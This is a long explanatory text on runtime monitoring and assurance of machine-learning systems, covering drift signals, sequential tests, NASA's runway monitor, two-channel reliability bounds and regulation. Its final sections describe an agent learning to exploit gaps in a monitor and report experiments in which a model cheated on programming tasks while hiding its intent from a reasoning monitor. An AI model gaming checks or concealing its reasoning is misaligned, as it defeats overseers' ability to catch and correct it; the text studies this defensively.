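The switch in the braking example needs only a speed, a distance and a formula. For tasks without such a formula, like finding tumours in scans, developers monitor something easier to measure, such as how unusual a scan is. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) calls such measurements surrogates. A surrogate is useful only if it changes when the model starts making mistakes.

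### Signals that stand in for a specification

The simplest monitor measures how far an input is from the training data. If the patients in the training data had an average age of 60 with a standard deviation of 10 years, a 90-year-old patient is three standard deviations away. Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure how different two images are, so for images the monitor usually compares the numbers one of the network's later layers computes from each image.

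SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues presented in 2020, uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then redraws it from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving scenes redraws them well but does poorly on unfamiliar conditions such as heavy snow. In a driving simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead.

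Other early monitors examined the network itself. In 2019, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each training image. Suppose the recorded patterns for "pedestrian" are 1100 and 1101. If the network labels a new image "pedestrian" with the pattern 0011, at least three neurons differ from each recorded pattern, and a monitor that tolerates a difference of one raises an alarm. SelfChecker, by Yan Xiao and colleagues (2021), infers an answer from the values in each layer and raises an alarm if the answers from chosen layers differ from the network's final answer. On image tests it flagged about 61% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones.

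For language models, the repeated samples used in self-consistency voting can also provide a warning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) grouped a model's answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and calculated the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 bits, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1 bit.

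| Signal | What it measures | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | How unusual the input is | A tumour overlooked in an ordinary scan |
| Reconstruction error | How badly an autoencoder redraws the input | A distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels |
| Disagreement between layers | Whether the layers point to the same answer | A mistake already present in the earlier layers |
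| Activation pattern | Whether similar neurons were on for this answer in training | A wrong answer with a common pattern |
| Entropy of sampled answers | How much the meaning varies between samples | A false belief that the model repeats every time |

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, its patients differ from those in the training data, but the young adults' risk is lower and easier to predict. A monitor that checks only the inputs may raise an alarm even though the predictions are as good as before.

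The same hospital could face a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children. The children's records at admission might look just like earlier ones, so the monitor would raise no alarm while the model underestimated their risk.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that developers could test a monitor for correctness on artificially altered inputs. This is much easier than collecting labelled examples of every possible change, but it shows only that the monitor recognises altered inputs. Developers also need to know how many of those inputs the model gets wrong, because a monitor that reacts to any change, like Cao and colleagues' general monitor, will often raise an alarm when the model still works.

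### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model makes one error in 1,000 outputs, and a monitor flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 errors and 4,995 of the 99,900 correct outputs. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are for actual errors. To raise that share to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

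The alarms are still useful for finding errors. A reviewer who checked the 5,085 outputs with alarms would find 90 errors, compared with about five in the same number of outputs chosen at random. Only about one in 9,500 of the outputs without an alarm is wrong. The monitor could therefore help to choose outputs for a person to review quickly. It would be a poor choice for stopping a train, because 98% of the stops would be unnecessary.

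The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the model errs. With SelfChecker's rates, about 77% of alarms would be real for a model that is wrong 10% of the time, but under 3% would be for one that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs. A monitor that performs well on a test set where the model errs often may therefore be of little use with a model that rarely errs.

Hospitals have had this problem. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues evaluated a sepsis model then used at hundreds of US hospitals on records of about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model missed two thirds of these cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. These alerts were about patients rather than the model's own errors, but when errors are rare, most alerts about them can be false for the same reason.

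### Repeated tests

An operator can also monitor the error rate over many outputs instead of judging each one. This requires *labels*, which record whether each output was right or wrong. Operators usually use a significance test to decide whether the rate has risen. At the 5% level, the test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when the rate has not risen.

That figure applies to a single test. An operator who tests a new batch of outcomes every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>). If each test instead covers all the outcomes collected so far, the chance rises more slowly because successive tests share data, but it still reaches about 25% after 20 evenly spaced tests, and a false alarm is practically certain if testing continues forever.

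If the operator makes each test stricter, real changes become harder to detect, as Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. Choosing one large sample in advance also works poorly, because nobody knows how many outcomes it will take to reveal a change.

### A running score

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a method that lets the operator look after every outcome. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each outcome it multiplies the score by

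1 + λ(*e* − ε<sub>0</sub>),

where *e* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and ε<sub>0</sub> is the highest acceptable error rate. The operator chooses λ, a positive number no larger than 1/ε<sub>0</sub>, so that the score can never become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α. One can think of the score as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the error rate is above ε<sub>0</sub>.

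The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. To see why, suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the probability *p* that the next output is wrong is at most ε<sub>0</sub>. The next multiplier then averages 1 + λ(*p* − ε<sub>0</sub>), which is at most 1, so the expected score never exceeds its starting value of 1.

Now suppose the score freezes at the first alarm. Freezing is the same as multiplying by 1 from then on, so the expected value still never exceeds 1. After *n* outcomes, the frozen score is at least 1/α if there has been an alarm and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least 1/α times the probability of an alarm by then. That probability is therefore at most α. This is true for every *n*, so it also holds for monitoring that never ends. The result is known as Ville's inequality, after a 1939 work by Jean Ville.

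The proof does not assume that the model stays the same or that its errors are independent, so unlike the proofs for self-testers, it covers programs that remember earlier inputs or learn from them.

Suppose the acceptable error rate is 1%, λ = 5 and α = 0.01. Each error multiplies the score by 5.95, each right answer multiplies it by 0.95, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. Three errors in a row at the start raise the score to about 211 and trigger the alarm.

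If the true error rate is 5%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.05 × ln 5.95 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 = 0.0404 per outcome. Reaching ln 100 = 4.61 therefore takes roughly 115 labelled outcomes. The average wait is somewhat longer, because the last error usually takes the score well past 100.

The choice of λ determines which increases the monitor can detect. The table gives the same estimate for other error rates.

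| True error rate | Outcomes before an alarm, λ = 1 | Outcomes before an alarm, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 1,180 | Often no alarm, because the score tends to fall |
| 5% | About 185 | About 115 |
| 10% | About 77 | About 35 |

With λ = 5, the monitor may never detect that the error rate has doubled to 2%. The operator can avoid guessing the right value by averaging two scores, one with λ = 1 and one with λ = 5. The average still starts at 1 and has the same bound on false alarms. Timans and colleagues also allow λ to change during monitoring, as long as it depends only on earlier outcomes.

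### When the error rate rises later

These figures assume that the error rate is already too high when monitoring starts. If the model instead works properly for the first 1,000 outcomes, with an error rate of 1%, the score with λ = 5 typically falls to about e<sup>−33</sup>. If the error rate then rises to 5%, the score first has to recover from this low value, so the alarm takes about 930 further outcomes instead of 115.

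The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues use in one version of their monitor, avoids this delay. It starts a new score at every outcome and adds up all the scores. With λ = 5, a long run of right answers brings the total to about 19 instead of nearly 0, so the monitor detects a later rise in errors much sooner. The guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will probably come eventually. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10,000, the average time before a false alarm is at least 10,000 outcomes.

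Some monitors test whether the average error rate since release is too high, which makes late changes hard to detect. If the error rate is 1% over the first 1,000 outcomes and then jumps to 5%, the average takes about another 333 outcomes to reach 2%. A test that allows for chance variation would need even more outcomes to detect the change.

### Late, missing and wrong labels

Timans and colleagues assume that the right answer, or label, becomes known after each decision and before the next. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that labels are usually unavailable in time, which rules out many early methods for detecting drift.

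Late labels delay alarms and can also cause false ones. A bank may learn of a default within months but must wait years to confirm that a borrower has repaid in full. If it counts each loan as soon as the outcome is known, the defaults come in first, and the score may rise even though the loans are no worse than before. The bank can avoid this by judging every loan at the same age, for example by whether the borrower has missed a payment in the first 12 months. But the alarm will then come at least 12 months after the bad decisions began.

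Checking only a random sample also delays the alarm. If a company checks 1% of the payments its invoice agent makes, the agent will make about 11,500 payments before the company has the 115 outcomes in the example. At an error rate of 5%, about 575 of those payments are wrong. The sample has to be random, because checking only payments that someone has complained about would greatly overstate the agent's error rate.

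The bound also applies to *recorded* errors, which may include mistakes by the reviewer. Suppose a language model checks the answers and marks 5% of the correct ones as errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the recorded rate is about 6%, and the score will soon raise an alarm about a model that is working properly.

### Detecting harmful changes without labels

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they usually rank inputs with large errors above those with small ones. The researchers use labelled data from before release to choose a threshold that separates the two groups. The monitor raises an alarm if the share of inputs above the threshold rises by more than chance would explain.

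One test of the method used US census data. For each state, a model was trained on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and was then applied to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the changes that made the predictions worse, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A monitor that tracked the average estimated error detected only 1% of the harmful changes.

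Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between slightly different versions of the same model. They train the network's last layer to represent a range of plausible settings, draw many versions from it, and measure how often each disagrees with the main model on a batch of inputs. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is higher than on, say, 95% of batches of familiar data. It needs no training data once the model is in use, which helps hospitals that cannot keep copies of private records. But at that threshold about 5% of familiar batches also raise an alarm, so a hospital that tests a batch every week would very likely have a false alarm within a year.

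All label-free methods depend on an assumption about how errors relate to what the monitor can observe. The bound on false alarms that Amoukou and colleagues prove holds only if inputs that exceed the threshold despite having small errors do not become more common after release, which cannot be checked without labels. As the new microbe in the sepsis example shows, no label-free method can detect a change in the right answers if the inputs and the model's outputs look exactly as before.

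### Combining a few labels with a judge

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to judge unlabelled outputs, then correct the error rate it estimates with a small number of true labels. Suppose the judge marks 8% of 1,000 unlabelled answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, people find 12 errors and the judge marks 9 as wrong. The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes it less variable, so the monitor can detect a change sooner.

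In the language-model test, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered benchmark questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate since the start crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. The method needed about 30 fewer labels but about 7,500 answers from the judge. Stronger judges led to earlier alarms. In a comparison of five judges, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

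The gain is modest, and the remaining delay is long even though most of the experiments used a fairly lenient setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. The method is most useful when labels come slowly. If the operator gets one label a day, an alarm 30 steps earlier means a month less of bad answers.

### Models that change after release

Retraining can hide a gradual decline if it also resets the baseline. Suppose an operator allows an error rate up to one percentage point above that of the latest model, and each monthly update raises the error rate by 0.9 points. The error rate can then rise from 1% to 11.8% in a year without an alarm, whereas a fixed limit would trigger one as soon as the rate exceeded it.

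Restarting the score after each update also raises the bound on the probability of a false alarm. With α = 0.01 and twelve restarts a year, the yearly bound is 12%. The operator can instead run one score through all the updates, because the proof of its bound still holds when the model changes. However, a long good record will then delay the alarm unless the operator uses something like the Shiryaev–Roberts total.

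*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model to new conditions with each batch of unlabelled inputs, for example by making its predictions more confident. This can help with noisy images, but it can also degrade the model until it gives the same answer to every input. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues monitor such models without labels by counting low-confidence predictions. They always compare the estimated error with that of the original model, so a decline cannot become the new baseline.

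Confidence is difficult to use as a monitoring signal here because adaptation changes it directly. A model that grows more confident without becoming more accurate would appear to improve. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each adapted model on the same 1,000 labelled examples, collected before release, and choose a new confidence threshold. The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on very noisy images for every adaptation method they tried, and it raised none on ordinary images. It also detected a model that had begun to assign every image to one class.

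They also found that confidence gave a closer estimate of the error than an energy score, which is also computed from the network's outputs. For methods that adapt only the last layer, however, a monitor using confidence raised no alarm under severe noise, and distance from a typical example of each class worked better. In the same study, Amoukou and colleagues' assumption did not hold for plain classification errors. No single signal seems to suit every model, so an operator who replaces the model may also have to change the monitor's signal.

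Zhang and colleagues later tested Schirmer's method on images with gradually increasing noise. It raised no alarm, while their own method and the one using only labels did. But the test used a fixed model, and Schirmer and colleagues had designed theirs for models that adapt.

### Separating harmless changes from harmful ones

WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' monitor, uses labels to avoid alarms about harmless changes. It ranks each new prediction error by size among earlier errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A running score like the one above grows only if the ranks depart from this pattern. When the hospital in their example begins to see more young adults, WATCH gives more weight to earlier young adult patients, so that it compares new patients with similar ones.

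A second monitor checks only the inputs. It determines when the reweighting starts and helps explain an alarm. If both monitors detect a change, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor does, the inputs look the same but the right answers have probably changed.

In a test on medical spending, the mix of patients changed after 500 cases without making the predictions less reliable. The standard version of the monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. For harmful changes on three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 475 to 813 for a method that tracks errors directly. Both had a 1% limit on false alarms, but the comparison somewhat favours WATCH because it looks for any unexplained change in the size of the errors, so it could also raise an alarm when they became unexpectedly small.

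The first four versions of the paper contained a mistaken theorem. The current version adds the missing condition that each new case must not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues state that the error does not affect their experiments.

### NASA's runway centreline monitor

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines several kinds of signal to monitor an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing. All tests took place in the X-Plane flight simulator, in runs of about three minutes each.

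He and Schumann analysed where the network fails and turned the results into rules for a monitor. The network's developers had trained it only on images from 9 a.m. A run counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline. The network worked well in the morning and even better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m. because the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The monitor therefore allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which seems to include half an hour of weaker performance. The time of day is also only a proxy for the shadow, whose position depends on the season and the direction of the runway.

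Other rules check whether the camera image is too dark or blurred, whether the network's estimates change abruptly, and whether the aircraft keeps heading away from the centreline. For example, an aircraft already too far to the right must not point further right for more than 10 seconds. The rules allow brief violations because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can switch between two networks instead of using the fallback controller. One network performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the camera lens. If the monitor detects dirt there, the system switches to the other network, which is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. It uses the fallback only if neither network meets the requirements, and a further rule prevents it from switching back and forth too often.

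He and Schumann do not report how many failures the monitor caught or how often it raised false alarms. Their study shows how engineers can turn a network's known weaknesses into rules, but measuring how well those rules work would require trials on real runways, especially for weaknesses the simulator does not reproduce.

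## What run-time evidence adds to an assurance case

An assurance case is made up of arguments, such as the argument that an aircraft steered by a network will stay near the centreline. The network did worse in afternoon tests, so this argument has to assume that nobody uses the system late in the day. He and Schumann's monitor checks this assumption and stops the network from steering after 2.30 p.m.

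In 2008, Rushby proposed using monitors as a source of evidence in assurance cases, an approach he called runtime certification. He meant it to supplement analysis and testing before release, not to replace them. A monitor needs an explicit claim to check, but aviation certifiers mostly prescribed the evidence and left the claims implicit. For example, they required a thorough form of testing without stating whether they wanted it as evidence of good requirements, adequate tests or the absence of unintended functions.

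### Assumptions, system and requirement

Rushby writes a safety argument in the form

*A*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *A*<sub>*n*</sub>, *S* ⊢ *R*.

This means that if all the assumptions *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>*n*</sub> hold, one can prove that the system *S* meets the requirement *R*. Some writers on assurance cases express doubt by adding a word such as "probably" to the conclusion. Rushby prefers to turn each doubt into an assumption, so that engineers can analyse it and sometimes monitor it.

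Suppose *R* is that the company in the earlier example never pays an unapproved invoice. *S* is the agent together with a wrapper that holds each payment until a monitor has found the approval. The argument assumes that every payment goes through the wrapper and that no two invoices have the same number. The company can monitor three things:

- **The assumptions.** It can compare the bank statement with the wrapper's log every day. A payment that appears only on the statement went around the wrapper.
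- **Departures from tested behaviour.** If the agent always opened the invoice before paying in tests, a payment without that step is unusual.
- **The requirement itself.** It can look for a manager's approval for each payment on the statement.

These alarms call for different responses. A payment that went around the wrapper may still have been approved, so a broken assumption does not always mean harm. Unusual behaviour may come from an error or from a situation that nobody tested. If the second explanation is more likely, Rushby suggests only logging it. An unapproved payment on the bank statement is a definite violation, but it appears there only after the money has gone.

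Rushby expects little benefit from monitoring individual components against their detailed requirements, because certified software usually meets them. Serious failures tend to come from mistakes in the requirements or from the way components interact.

### The Boeing 777 incident

Some assumptions are hard to monitor. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 38,000 feet when the crew saw a low-airspeed warning. The display also showed the aircraft slipping fully to the right, according to the official Australian investigation, ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007). The nose then pitched up. The crew disconnected the autopilot and stabilised the aircraft, which by then had climbed above 41,000 feet, according to a US safety directive quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial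 Loss of Control, off Perth*. They returned to Perth and landed.

The autopilot had been responding to wrong data from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with several accelerometers. Rushby explains that the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed there would be at most one. He argues that no monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because it is not always possible to tell which components are faulty.

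*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* reports that one of the accelerometers was already known to be faulty, and that a software error let the unit use its data anyway. This weakens the argument above, because a monitor could have checked a narrower rule, that the unit never uses a sensor it has recorded as faulty. But someone would have had to think of that rule, and the error had been in the software from the beginning without showing up in testing.

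Rushby's alternative is to monitor for departures from tested behaviour. A tool can record relations between variables that held in every test, and a monitor can check them in flight. He advises against deriving these relations from the program's code, because they would then include any bug in it. This kind of monitor can catch a fault that nobody foresaw, but only if the fault breaks a relation that the tool recorded.

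### What failure-free trials can support

Tests before release and records from actual use can both supply trials without a failure. If a program fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability that it survives *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*np*</sup>. That probability falls to 5% when *n* = ln 20/*p*, or about 3/*p*. So after 3/*p* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below *p*.

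Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or 4,603 for 99% confidence. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

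The calculation requires trials drawn at random from real use, a correct judgement of every outcome, and a program and environment that stay the same. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers these conditions demanding even for a target of one in 1,000. If the invoice agent makes 100 payments a day, the company needs 30 days without a wrong payment to support that target. If the supplier updates the model every month, the evidence is out of date as soon as the company has collected it.

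Aircraft engineers need far fewer trials because they also examine the design. Suppose their analysis makes them 95% confident that a program has no faults, and assume that a faulty version would fail at a constant but unknown rate. The program then runs for *n* hours without a failure. If the rate were high, the program would probably have failed already, and if it were very low, a failure soon would be unlikely. Whatever the rate, the chance of a failure is at most 1.3% in the next *n* hours and under 4% in the next 10*n*. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that without the analysis, the chance would be about 50% for the next *n* hours.

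An airline could therefore test for 10,000 hours, fly a few aircraft for 100,000 hours in the first year, and use that experience to justify the following year's flights. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start if the prior confidence is justified.

They do not think anyone can justify such confidence in a large neural network, because nobody understands how it works in enough detail. Developers can examine a simple monitor around the network much more thoroughly than the network itself.

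### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculated how much such a monitor can add. The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and had a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hardwired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

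Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The bound follows in four steps:

1. If the backup is perfect, the two systems together never fail.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main system does.
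3. The two systems together therefore fail at most as often as the main system fails *and* the backup is imperfect.
4. Whether the backup is imperfect does not depend on the current demand, so it gives no information about whether the main system will fail on it. The probability of both is *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the bound is 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−5</sup>. The same reasoning applies to a monitor on a continuously running system, with a failure rate in place of *p*<sub>A</sub>.

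Engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs in this way, because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The bound avoids this problem because a backup is either perfect on all inputs or not.

The figure of 10<sup>−5</sup> is an average over the uncertainty about the backup. In a million demands, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of up to about 1,000. In the 1% case, running the system for longer will not bring the failure rate down to 10<sup>−5</sup>.

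Assessors also have to estimate the two probabilities, and their doubts about them may be connected. If the main system fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the backup's developers may have misunderstood them too. Suppose assessors think the developers are equally likely to have understood the requirements well, which would make the probabilities 0.0002 and 0.002, or badly, which would make them 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still one in 1,000 and 1%, but the average of the product is 1.64 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, higher than the 10<sup>−5</sup> obtained by multiplying the averages.

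Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding an allowance *C* for mistakes common to both systems, and assume that such a mistake makes the whole system fail on every demand. They suggest setting *C* to 10<sup>−5</sup>, similar to limits British nuclear assessors use. This raises the bound to about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. With this allowance, improving either system further makes little difference.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) developed an alternative that does not require independent beliefs. If assessors are 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>−4</sup> and 90% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>−4</sup>, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10<sup>−8</sup>. The 10<sup>−8</sup> limit is the product of the two limits, and the remaining 15% doubt is the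 sum of the two doubts, 5% and 10%. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) later extended the approach to backups that are only "quasi-perfect".

### Where the bound stops

A monitor for an AI agent can have the same role as the backup. If a model update makes the agent break a rule ten times as often, the bound also rises tenfold, but the evidence about the monitor remains valid.

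The fourth step of the derivation fails if the agent adapts to the monitor. An agent that learns which payments get through may find a gap and use it repeatedly, so it will break the rule more often when the monitor is imperfect. For an agent that would use such a gap in one payment out of ten, the bound is 10<sup>−1</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−3</sup>, even if the agent broke the rule only once in 1,000 payments during testing.

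| Case | Main system fails | Monitor imperfect | Allowance *C* | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | None | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| With common mistakes | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Better system and monitor | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | About 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| After a bad update | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
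| Agent exploits a gap | 10<sup>−1</sup> if there is a gap | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | About 10<sup>−3</sup> |

False alarms need a separate calculation because only the monitor can raise them, so the main system's reliability doesn't reduce them. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want stronger evidence about the monitor when a false alarm could have serious consequences. A false warning about fuel may only send the pilots to a checklist, whereas the reset on Flight 903 blanked the pilots' screens.

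The monitor on Flight 903 worked as designed, which shows that a monitor can check its stated property perfectly even when that property is a poor guide to danger. The Airbus A340 had the opposite problem. Its fuel computers and warning system gave no warning because they shared a mistaken way of judging whether a fuel computer was healthy.

Building monitors from the assurance case, as Rushby proposed, makes a shared mistake less likely, but the people who write the case can still overlook a hazard. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have given a warning much earlier than a low level in one tank.

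### Layers of monitors around AI

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in the learned components and surrounding them with simpler ones. This works best when the monitor does not itself need AI. For example, an ordinary navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area, however the AI behaves.

A self-driving car is harder to monitor because the monitor needs data on what is on the road. If that data comes from the AI's own perception, the monitor will miss any pedestrian the AI misses. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software's classification of the woman the car hit changed repeatedly in the last few seconds, between vehicle, bicycle and other or unknown object. The software never correctly predicted her path, so a monitor checking the car's planned path against that data would have had little reliable information to use.

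A monitor with simpler sensors avoids this dependence but tends to react late and abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose layers, as in nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. Suppose a car's main AI identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and decides to drive over it. A simple emergency braking system detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. A middle layer with its own AI perception could have changed lanes earlier.

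The safety argument depends on the emergency brake, and the middle layer only has to make hard stops rare enough to be acceptable. That requires much weaker evidence than relying on the middle layer for safety would, which matters because nobody can show that two AI systems will fail independently. But the argument covers only dangers that braking can avert. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

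They also want monitors to track less serious events, called *safety performance indicators*. For example, a car might be designed to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

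### Systems that check their own certification

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a robot or aircraft could check during use whether it is still within the limits of its certification. If it leaves those limits, it should detect the problem and keep it from getting worse, but the researchers do not expect it to re-certify itself, despite the title.

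Their design combines a *self model*, which describes what each part of the system can currently do, with a *safety model*, which contains the limits from the assurance case. Suppose a drone must send its status to the operator at least once a second, and its antenna is damaged. The drone updates its self model, and a monitor checks whether the drone can still meet the requirement. If only the receiving side of the antenna is broken, the drone can keep transmitting and continue its flight. If it can't transmit, it may have to land.

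This is a proposed design, and Fisher and colleagues report no trials of it. They expected to write the monitors by hand, because extracting the limits automatically from long safety documents would be too complex. A learned model is also harder to describe than an antenna. A company can record that its agent's model has changed, but without new tests it does not know what the new model can do.

The company's argument about unapproved payments still holds after a model update if the new model cannot bypass the wrapper. An argument that the agent rarely pays the wrong supplier relies on tests of the model, so the company has to repeat those tests after the update.

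### What regulators ask for

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, apply, suppliers will have to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must write a plan for this and report serious incidents to the authorities. The system must record events automatically, and organisations that use it must monitor its operation. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the supplier specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

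The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a similar arrangement for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. It issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. A manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for tumour-detection software might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of scans.

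Aviation guidance is more cautious about models that change. A 2024 concept paper from the EU's aviation safety agency asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions the design covers, but it excludes models that keep learning in operation. Older guidelines give credit for monitors. Littlewood and Rushby report that if an aircraft system's monitor meets the highest level of assurance, the main software can be developed to a level two steps lower and the system can still reach the highest level.

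These rules require different amounts of outside checking. The FDA reviews a change plan before the manufacturer uses it, while under the EU Act many suppliers of high-risk systems will do the initial assessment themselves. A monitoring plan shows only that a supplier intends to look for errors. A regulator would need the monitoring data to judge how many errors the supplier finds.

### What AI developers report

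Most public information about how companies monitor their language models comes from the companies themselves. In 2026, OpenAI described monitoring whole sequences of actions by models that work on long tasks. This makes sense because each step of an attack can look harmless by itself, as in the STAC collection. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, had become less useful for monitoring.

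This matters to any safety argument that relies on reading the model's reasoning. In experiments OpenAI published in 2025, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it often kept cheating without writing about it. In Rushby's terms, the argument assumes that the written reasoning reveals what the model is trying to do. Like the assumption in the Boeing 777, this is hard to monitor directly, because a model that hides its intentions leaves little sign of them in its reasoning.

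OpenAI's 2026 statements also discuss safety cases for training. A model in training may already run programs and use tools, so a safety case that covers only the period after release would omit any harm the model could do before then.

Outside reviews of such arguments are still uncommon. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by one of its models was very low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

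An outside reviewer can test a monitor by planting violations and counting how many it catches. If the monitor catches all 300 violations in a random sample, the 3/*p* rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. The result does not cover violations the reviewer did not think of. The reviewer also has to repeat the test if the company changes the monitor or the model learns to avoid it.
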